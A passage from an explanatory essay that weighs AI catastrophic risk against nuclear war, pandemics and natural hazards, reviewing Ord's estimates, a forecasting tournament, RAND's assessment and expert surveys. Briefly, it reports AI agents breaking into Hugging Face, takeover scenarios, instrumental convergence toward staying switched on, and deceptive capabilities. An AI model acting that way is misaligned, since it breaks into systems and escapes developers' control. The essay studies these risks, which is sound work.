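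Averaging a risk over a century hides when the danger arrives. If all of the 1% chance in the worked example fell after 2030, North Korea was the bigger danger in August 2017 and AI was the bigger danger over the century. Coxon's warning raises the same timing problem because it was about future models.

Musk's comparison was also uneven because North Korea is a single state, while AI is a whole technology with all its uses and users. It would be more even to compare AI with nuclear weapons in general, or North Korea with one AI company or system. More careful lists have a milder form of this problem. AEI's list of the six areas of risk that Congress asked to have assessed puts "the use and development of artificial intelligence", which is an activity, beside nuclear war and asteroid impacts, which are events.

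The ranking of hazards can depend on how they are grouped. Suppose that AI has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe, made up of 2% from misuse, 2% from loss of control and 2% from accidents, and that pandemics have a 4% chance. AI ranks first as a single entry, but pandemics rank first if each kind of AI catastrophe is listed separately, even though the total risk from AI is the same. Splitting pandemics into natural and engineered ones could change the order again.

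### Conditions, history and overlap

The estimate "If anyone builds superintelligence, there is a 20% chance that everyone dies" is conditional because it assumes that someone builds superintelligence, and listeners easily forget the "if". The overall chance of that catastrophe is 10% if the chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century is 50%, but only 1% if that chance is 5%. An estimate for nuclear war needs no such condition, because nuclear weapons already exist, so it is not directly comparable with the 20% figure.

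Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Coxon seems to be about this condition. LeCun could in principle accept a high conditional estimate and still give a low overall one.

Estimates also depend on what people do. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would take time and money away from safety research and make it harder for the two to cooperate on it. If they are right, an estimate that assumes a race should be higher than one that assumes cooperation. Warnings are therefore hard to check afterwards, because if a forecaster assumes that nobody will act, and governments do act, the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

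Researchers can count past pandemics and volcanic eruptions. For nuclear war, they have the two bombings of 1945, several false alarms and eight decades without another attack, but they have no past AI catastrophes to count. PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* describes a study of AI, pandemics, supervolcanoes and solar flares, which concluded that AI most likely posed the highest risk of the four and was also the hardest to predict. Both findings could be true, but the top-ranked hazard then has the weakest evidence for its rank, and another team could reasonably have placed it elsewhere.

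RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which Congress requested, estimates the likelihood and consequences of each hazard only "where feasible". Different specialists wrote the chapters on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, which is sensible but makes it harder to be sure that they all applied the same standard.

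A hazard with no historical record is not necessarily safe. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone could usefully define superintelligence if people cannot currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They point out that people would have found viruses hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Their argument seems logically sound, but it only removes a reason to think the probability is low, without giving any reason to think it is high.

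The remaining problem is that the hazards overlap, because AI could cause a catastrophe by making a war or a pandemic more likely. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two rivals might each expect to win a war. A country that feared its rival's AI would soon find its submarines and mobile missile launchers might be quicker to fire in a crisis. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so competition over AI could worsen a dispute that already risks war.

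Fearon doubts some of this, and thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. AI might also lower other risks, for instance by helping inspectors monitor arms control agreements. PreventionWeb suggests that it could also reduce the danger from engineered pandemics and solar flares. It is therefore unclear whether the overlap should raise or lower AI's total.

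Even if everyone agreed on the size of the overlap, they would still have to decide where to count it. Suppose AI has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself this century, and nuclear war has a 10% chance, of which 3 percentage points exist only because of AI. For simplicity, assume that at most one of these catastrophes occurs.

| Where the 3 points go | AI | Nuclear war | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
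| Nuclear war | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| AI | 9% | 7% | 16% |
| Both | 9% | 10% | 19% |

Counting the 3 points under both headings exaggerates the total danger. Counting them once avoids this, but then which hazard ranks higher depends on where they are counted. A government planning shelters would want to count them under nuclear war, because people need protection from the bombs whatever caused the war, while a government deciding how to regulate AI would want to count them under AI.

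### Advice on comparing risks

Chemical companies had to explain unfamiliar risks to the public long before AI companies did. In *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988) advised plant managers on discussing toxic emissions with their neighbours. They sorted risk comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable they expected people to find them.

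They gave the highest rank to comparisons of the same risk at two different times, comparisons with an official standard, and comparisons between different estimates of the same risk. Comparisons with the risks of an alternative, with the risk on the plant's worst day, and with other causes of the same disease ranked lower. Comparisons of unrelated risks ranked lowest and were labelled "rarely acceptable". Their classic example is a manager who tells people at a public meeting that the plant endangers them less than driving there did. The audience is likely to take this to mean that anyone who drives has no right to complain about the plant.

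Musk's comparison of AI with North Korea would fall into the bottom rank, as would most claims that rank AI against other hazards. By the same advice, a speaker would do better to compare this year's estimate of AI risk with last year's, or one specialist's estimate with another's. But the manual is mostly about managers who want to make a risk look small, and technologists who warn about AI want the opposite. For a serious risk, Covello and colleagues advised companies to admit it, offer comparisons that show how serious it is, and focus on what they are doing about it. In a separate checklist, Sandman told speakers to ask whether a comparison would seem self-serving and, if so, whether they had acknowledged their own stake. The head of an AI company could use that advice whether he wanted to alarm people or calm them.

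The manual's ranking of risk comparisons was based on experience. In its examples, the Chemical Manufacturers Association asked readers to imagine running an ethylene oxide plant whose emissions caused an estimated 0.007 additional cancers a year among 3,500 people. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, showed fourteen of the manual's example statements to four varied groups of people and asked how acceptable each one was. The answers did not correlate with the manual's ranking.

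Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, said they were surprised by Roth and colleagues' results, especially by how well the comparisons of unrelated risks had done. They pointed out that the study had used only one scenario, in which the community was calm, and predicted that such comparisons would do worse with an angry or distrustful audience. Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, gave more than 200 New Jersey residents either the original scenario or one involving conflict. Neither scenario produced the predicted ranking, and people differed so much that no single ranking could have fitted them all. In a later note on Covello and colleagues' manual, Sandman conceded that research had not supported all of its "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he stood by the advice about the worst comparisons.

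Slovic and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 117 people acted as jurors in the trial of a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All the jurors learned that attending the school for three years carried a lifetime risk of death of 0.23 in a million. Some also saw a table that put the risk per million at 11 for eating peanut butter every day, 170 for a daily diet soft drink and 88,000 for twenty years of smoking. Some of those jurors then read a reply from an expert witness for the school, who said that accepting one risk does not make a smaller one acceptable, and that the children had no choice about theirs.

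| What the jurors saw | Jurors | Perceived risk, from 1 to 7 | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos risk only | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| Asbestos risk and comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| Asbestos risk, comparisons and reply | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons made the risk seem much smaller, and the reply cancelled their effect entirely. Slovic and colleagues acknowledged that the groups were small and the trial was artificial. The jurors also had a number for the asbestos risk, while an audience hearing about AI catastrophe has no such number for that risk. Still, the result suggests that people care whether a comparison is fair once somebody raises the question.

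### Greater risk and higher priority

Slovic and colleagues thought it reasonable to use comparisons to give people a sense of how large a risk is. They objected to using comparisons to decide which risks to ignore or how much to spend on reducing them, because those decisions depend on more than the expected number of deaths. Ranking claims and parity claims about AI differ in the same way.

Suppose one hazard causes a million expected deaths a year, and governments already spend so much on it that another billion dollars would reduce the risk by only 0.1%, preventing 1,000 deaths a year. A second hazard causes 100,000 expected deaths a year, but hardly anyone works on it, and a billion dollars would reduce the risk by 5%, preventing 5,000 deaths a year. The next billion would be better spent on the second hazard, even though it is a tenth of the size. If nobody could do anything about a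 hazard, it would deserve no money even if it were the deadliest on the list.

Priority therefore depends on the size of the risk, how much people can do about it, and how much they are already doing. Hinton's remark that people know how to deal with climate change but not with AI is partly about what people can do, and it can support giving AI either higher or lower priority. If nobody knows what would make AI safe, money spent on the problem may achieve nothing. But early research may also achieve a great deal in a field where little is known.

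### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that, in risk management, the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He offered his title as a slogan because he thought this rule needed one as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

The argument starts from two kinds of error, a false negative, which means ignoring a real danger, and a false positive, which means guarding against one that doesn't exist. When one error would do much more harm than the other, sensible institutions try harder to avoid it. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. If AI could cause extinction, a false negative might lead to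 eight billion deaths. Price concludes that people who want to set the concern aside must meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want to investigate it.

Price mainly criticised a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and described such talk as fearmongering. He argued that the editors could not have had the expertise to be so certain when some of the field's leading scientists disagreed with them, though he did not claim that they were wrong about AI. He also asked whether sceptics who do have the expertise had realistically estimated the chance that they were mistaken.

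Price used the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven, to consider how low the risk from AI should be. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price thought AI should be much safer than either figure implied, and suggested commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk. The units are hard to compare, because a flight is a single event that airlines repeat millions of times, and it isn't obvious whether the equivalent for AI is one new model, one year of research or the whole attempt to build superintelligence.

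Price considered the objection that the shuttle engineers had evidence for their probabilities and AI specialists don't. He replied that this was a difference of degree, because there had been no large statistical trials of the shuttle either, and risk managers routinely have to work with rough judgements. Unlike an estimate of extinction risk, though, the shuttle estimates could later be checked. Two of the 135 missions ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68, which was much closer to the engineers' estimates than to the managers'.

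Price also discussed Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth seems to justify paying. By the same reasoning, a critic could stop almost any project by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepted that this was a reasonable point and said any practical answer would have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thought the objection did not apply to AI, because the probabilities that specialists claim are "very far from tiny".

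That reply will satisfy only someone who trusts the specialists' figures as at least a rough guide. Price would also have to answer the objection again if specialists ever lowered their estimates to one in a million. That chance of extinction is tiny, but it would still be unacceptable by the standard that Price borrowed from aviation.

Price's rule justifies paying attention to AI risk, but nuclear war and engineered pandemics meet the same low threshold, and the rule can't rank hazards that meet it. It therefore gives some support to the CAIS statement but none to Musk's or Coxon's claims that AI is worse.

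The rule also doesn't show how far governments should go. Investigating a danger is fairly cheap, so a false positive does little harm. Stopping AI development would be expensive, and if Zuckerberg and Ng are right that AI will save lives and help with other hazards, a mistaken ban could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. The case for a ban would therefore need much better evidence than the case for research. Price himself made the modest recommendation that people concerned about AI's immediate risks work together with those concerned about its long-term risks.

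### The nuclear analogy

Governments might learn from the history of nuclear weapons without deciding whether AI is more dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that try to draw such lessons from the early years of nuclear technology, Cold War strategy, international agreements, and the regulation of nuclear power stations.

Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology give similar reasons. Both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, give an advantage to the countries that lead in them, and could transform society. Many writers also point to the scale of the possible harm, since nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent for a technology that could cause a global catastrophe. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares the consequences of the two technologies rather than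 how they work, and emphasises that some failures would be irreversible. None of these similarities shows that a catastrophe from AI is as likely as a nuclear war.

Hatz lists considerable differences between AI and nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon is a particular kind of weapon, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but private companies lead AI development, and AI changes faster. Nuclear bombs require rare materials and elaborate facilities, while Makrehchi notes that AI models spread cheaply once released. After Hiroshima, countries also broadly agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but there is no comparable agreement about AI.

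Critics of the analogy rely heavily on these differences when they discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency, Altman's favourite precedent. The agency's inspectors track physical materials, which is far easier than tracking software. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and an equivalent for AI would have to keep up with a faster technology in the hands of private companies. Several scholars therefore suggest that governments control advanced chips much as they control uranium, since chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Hatz reports that even Sastry and colleagues, who developed this idea, see limits to the parallel. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and nuclear technology has no equivalent to releasing the weights of a trained model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Baker is more hopeful, and thinks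 inspectors could handle the problem if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods early.

Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues they matter less than the critics suppose, because scholars often use the analogy for purposes that don't require a close resemblance. One purpose is to borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war if both would perish, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under their proposal, countries would hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because their rivals could attack the infrastructure it requires.

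Scholars also look to nuclear history for mistakes to avoid. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and they warn that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and Ord argues from this that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because secrecy would not keep competitors far enough behind to give them time for it.

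Although the Baruch Plan failed, it also provides a precedent for proposing international control of AI, because world powers seriously discussed giving up control of the most powerful weapon ever made. Hatz thinks that this widens the range of policies people are willing to consider. It doesn't show whether those policies would work, and the nuclear precedent is not encouraging.

Hatz's selection of sources probably favours the nuclear analogy. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI governance or did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case, so a scholar who simply found the comparison useless would probably have been excluded. Her review is therefore good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but weaker evidence that it helps them. Borrowed concepts can also mislead. The term "arms race" is common in popular discussion of AI, but Hatz reports that scholars tend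 to reject it for AI competition as a whole because AI is not a weapon system.

Nuclear technology also has only one history, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, so nobody can check whether a different decision in the 1940s would have turned out better. The lesson depends on which period a writer chooses. The earlier works in the review tended to compare AI with nuclear technology in the 1940s, when scientists were warning of the danger and governments had barely begun to respond. More recent works often compare it with the later period of treaties and inspections. Hatz suggests that the most relevant comparison may be changing faster than researchers can study it.

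## Expert estimates of AI and other catastrophic risks

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of several hazards would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. His table is probably the best-known attempt to compare AI with other hazards on one scale.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
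| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All hazards, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

By these figures, AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war and accounts for more than half of the total risk. Ord told readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If he had overestimated the risk from AI and underestimated the risk from nuclear war by that much, AI would still rank well above nuclear war. But if he had made the same errors with AI and engineered pandemics, pandemics would rank above AI.

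Ord could use the geological record to estimate the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes. For AI, he started from the view, common among specialists, that AI has about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. To reach his estimate of 1 in 10, he had to assume that about a fifth of those futures end in catastrophe, and nobody has data on that. He also allowed for the precautions he expected people to take. Without them, he put the total risk nearer 1 in 3.

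RAND's 2024 assessment lists Ord's estimate for nuclear war as 0.01%, a tenth of the figure in his book. This is probably a misprint, but a reader who relied on it would think Ord had rated AI a thousand times as dangerous as nuclear war.

### The persuasion tournament

Ord's numbers are one person's judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities when there are no frequencies to count. The Forecasting Research Institute used it in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty were specialists, 32 of them in AI and the rest in nuclear war, biology, climate change or existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says that both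 groups had "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future".

The participants first answered the questions alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), there were 59 questions, and the organisers then put superforecasters and specialists into separate online groups. Next they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. In the last stage, participants also saw another team's arguments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that participants were rewarded for persuasive explanations as well as accurate predictions.

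The organisers could not reward forecasters for being right about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already described this problem and proposed scoring people partly on how well they predicted other forecasters' judgements. This encourages participants to understand views they don't share, but it can't detect a mistake that everyone makes.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

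| Hazard | Extinction: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Catastrophe: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 8% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1% | 0.01% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% | 0.85% |

AI specialists supplied the 3% estimate for AI and nuclear specialists supplied the 0.55% estimate for nuclear war, so the gap between the figures may partly reflect differences between the two groups. If both groups exaggerate the danger they study, the errors may partly cancel out in the comparison, but if AI specialists exaggerate more, the gap is too wide. The superforecasters' estimates don't have this problem, because the same people judged every hazard.

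The specialists' and superforecasters' estimates differed about eightfold for extinction from AI, almost as much for extinction from nuclear war, and a hundredfold for extinction from engineered pandemics. Both groups considered extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, so people who disagree strongly about the size of these risks may still roughly agree on their relative size.

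*The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, explains that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should have led them to converge on good predictions, but they mostly didn't. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, and that the specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence supporting what they already thought because the date when they might be proved wrong was so far away. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

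That may be part of the explanation, but reasonable people can also start from different assumptions and find the other side's evidence too weak to overturn them. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical of the risk. The worried group's final median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants looked for events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds, but even the most informative ones they found would have closed only a small part of the gap.

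### Extinction or catastrophe

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from superintelligent AI and 1% from nuclear war. For the death of at least a billion people, the medians were 5% for AI and 10% for nuclear war.

The next table divides each source's estimate for AI by its estimate for nuclear war. A ratio above 1 means that the estimated risk from AI is greater.

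| Source | Extinction or existential catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Ord, 2020 | 100 | No estimate |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| RAND, 2024 | No estimate | No estimate |

AI ranks above nuclear war in every estimate of extinction risk. For catastrophe, the superforecasters and the Oxford respondents rank nuclear war above AI, and the specialists' ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk falls to 1.5. These sources therefore give some support to Musk's claim that AI is "far more dangerous than nukes" if he meant extinction, but much less if he meant the deaths of hundreds of millions of people.

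A nuclear war could easily kill a tenth of humanity, but it would be very hard for one to kill everyone. RAND describes a general expert consensus that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction, at least with arsenals like today's. The superforecasters' median probability of nuclear extinction is about 2% of their median probability of nuclear catastrophe, compared with 18% for AI. Many of them evidently thought that an AI capable of killing hundreds of millions of people would be harder to survive than a nuclear war. The Oxford respondents may have thought so too, since they gave a 5% chance both to AI killing a billion people and to AI causing extinction.

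Ratios such as 5 or 100 also rest on few independent opinions. Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom were colleagues at Oxford, and many of the tournament's specialists came from the effective altruism movement, which has promoted work on existential risk. About 42% of the specialists said they had attended one of the movement's meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters arrived at almost the same ratio for extinction despite their weaker ties to the movement, which is some reassurance that the ratio does not only reflect the movement's views.

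### RAND's refusal to give a number

RAND's researchers gave their own probabilities for only three of the six hazards Congress had asked about. They put the chance of a supereruption at 0.0067% a year, or about one every 15,000 years, and expected an asteroid large enough to devastate the whole world to strike about once every 10 million years. They put the chance of more than 4°C of warming at below 1%. For nuclear war, they reported only other people's estimates, which range from negligible to more than 80% for this century. They gave no figure for pandemics, and called the likelihood of a catastrophe involving AI "deeply uncertain".

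They used "deep uncertainty" to mean that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, which model of the future to use or what probabilities to put into it. They thought a structured elicitation would probably not help with a risk this new, and they would have had little confidence in a number from any source. They also objected to ranking the six hazards by probability, because supervolcanoes and AI differ so much that a focus on probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could cause harm, how bad that harm would be, how good the evidence was, and what people could do.

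They concluded that the main danger of AI was its effect on other risks. For example, a faulty warning system might make a leader believe that a nuclear attack had begun, or a program for finding drugs might help someone design a poison. They also considered a takeover by AI and called its likelihood over the next hundred years unknowable. But they found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years, and described such scenarios as thought exercises in philosophical circles. That description has become outdated since 2024. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came nowhere near taking over the world, but they provided real evidence about how developers can lose control of a system.

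RAND's researchers suggested that the risk is low, without saying how low. They wrote that there is no compelling evidence for a takeover within 30 years, and inadequate evidence that AI's effect on other dangers would lead to a global catastrophe in that time. A reader might take this to mean a risk of one in a hundred or one in a million. The researchers were also unsure whether the danger was growing. In one table they listed the risk from AI as "increasing" over the next decade, but in the accompanying text they wrote that the uncertainties make it difficult to determine the change with any confidence.

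### Estimates for AI alone

Larger groups have given estimates for AI without comparing it with other hazards. Researchers have repeatedly asked people who had published machine learning papers for the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". RAND reports a median of 5% among 352 respondents in 2016, 2% among 296 in a similar survey in 2019, and 5% among 559 in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5% among the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 edition.

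The repeated 5% suggests more agreement than there was. The mean in 2023 was 9%, because a minority gave much higher answers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The question also had no end date, so the answers are not directly comparable with the tournament's figures, which stop at 2100.

Some of this disagreement is between professional groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports how strongly 111 experts agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among those in industry. Overall, 43% agreed with the statement, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

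The survey also found that the experts who worried least were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that both sides have gaps in their knowledge.

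The sample was small and uneven. Only 10% of the 1,090 people who received the survey answered it. The respondents included about ten safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts ranked 24 risks from AI against each other. The organisers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. They put the probability at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and at 16.6% for races between developers or countries. They gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10%.

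These percentages look much more alarming than the tournament's, largely because the thresholds differ. The Delphi experts counted more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as a catastrophe. A single very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, so the 21.5% and its 8% for nuclear war refer to quite different events.

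The Delphi figures are also hard to combine. If the 24 risks were independent, with eighteen at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 89%, which few of the experts can have believed. The risks overlap heavily. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Experts may also have read the scale differently. The organisers say that the percentages summarise beliefs, "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the scale could push some risks over or under 10%.

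The experts expected precautions to help, but even with precautions they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. These estimates can help a government decide which AI risks to work on first, but not whether to spend additional money on AI or on pandemics.

### Why the numbers are weak

How an estimate was made matters more than how many people made it. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected published estimates and judged the methods behind them on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for researchers, and usefulness for policy. The methods ranged from one person's opinion to surveys, structured elicitation and models that break a disaster down into steps. Beard and his co-authors found no single best method. Their main complaint was that existential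 risk researchers keep citing estimates from poor versions of each method when better versions exist.

Estimates of AI risk are hard to improve by any method. With no past AI catastrophes to provide a base rate (the frequency of similar events), forecasters must first decide what AI resembles. The risk looks very low if AI is like earlier technologies, none of which caused extinction, and much higher if it is like the arrival of a more capable species. The estimate depends mostly on this choice, and forecasters can't determine from the data which comparison is right.

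Most of the forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for decades. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, there is little good evidence on whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones. The best available check comes from the tournament's shorter-term questions. In 2025, the organisers scored 38 that had resolved by mid-year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that specialists and superforecasters performed equally well overall. Their record therefore gives no general reason to trust the specialists' 3% estimate for extinction from AI over the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse.

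Superforecasters did badly on some questions about AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasters who gave a low estimate of the danger because they expected slow progress should probably have raised it by now. But some superforecasters may have doubted that capable AI would be dangerous, and this result is not evidence against that view. All of these forecasts were made before ChatGPT launched, so they are a poor guide to what the same people think in 2026.

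Wording affects the answers in ways that are hard to justify. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, some respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Others gave a median of 10% for the chance that the same outcome would happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the extra detail presumably made it easier to picture. Similarly, the survey's median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same thing.

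Forecasters also estimate very small probabilities badly, and ordinary scoring does little to correct them. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is 1 in 100,000 and a forecaster says 1%, she exaggerates the risk a thousandfold but adds only about 0.0001 to her score on average. Saying that a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads would add 0.01, a hundred times as much. A forecaster can therefore qualify as a superforecaster while being very bad at distinguishing a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance, a skill that estimates of extinction risk require.

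In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the tournament's lead researcher said that the format of a question can greatly affect the answer. When his team asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they showed people examples of very rare events and asked for odds instead, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000. By comparison, the specialists and superforecasters in the tournament differed about AI by a factor of only eight. The format probably affects tournament participants less than the public, because they are more used to probabilities.

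Finally, the people who give estimates are not representative of everyone who could. People who think AI is harmless are unlikely to make a career of AI safety or spend four months debating extinction online, which raises the average estimate among those who do, while people who think AI is extremely dangerous may refuse to work for an AI company, which lowers the industry's average. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

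### Whether governments should use them

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They wrote that a forecaster can base a probability on past frequencies, as an insurer does, or on a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does when calculating an asteroid's orbit. Neither exists for extinction from AI, which leaves only personal judgement. They thought that expressing this judgement as a number gave a false impression of precision. They also suspected that the estimates were too high, partly because overestimating a small risk barely worsens a forecaster's score.

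Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also political. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them, including those who disagree, reasons they can examine. A median expert estimate of 3% is not such a reason if the experts cannot explain why it is 3% and not 0.03%. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody knows how large the risk is, and they do not claim that it is negligible.

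In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger replies that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, even when they don't state them. Whether a government ignores AI or bans it, it is acting on an implicit estimate of the risk. Writing that estimate down as a number at least lets other people challenge it. RAND's verdict on an AI takeover was "no compelling evidence", and without a number, a reader who disagrees cannot tell how large the disagreement is.

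Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose a government values each life at $1 million, so that eight billion lives are worth $8,000 trillion, and some measure would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. The measure is worth about $3 trillion by the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and $24 trillion by the specialists' 3%. If it costs $10 billion, the government should adopt it whichever group is right. If it costs $10 trillion, it is worth adopting only by the specialists' estimate, and four months of argument did not settle which group to believe.

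Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the true probability may lie far outside that range. If it were one in a million, the measure would be worth $800 million, and even the $10 billion version would cost more than it was worth. They therefore preferred policies that would help even if AI posed no threat to human survival. Better defences against cyberattacks would qualify, and a government could adopt them without first agreeing on a probability.

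## How the public ranks AI among other threats

The public considers nuclear war more likely than AI to cause human extinction, whereas specialists and superforecasters have rated AI as the more likely cause. In most polls AI also ranks behind climate change and pandemics, but the gap depends heavily on the question. In one American poll from April 2023, 46% of people were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 52% who were concerned about climate change. In another from the same month, 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, which put it last of five.

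### Before ChatGPT

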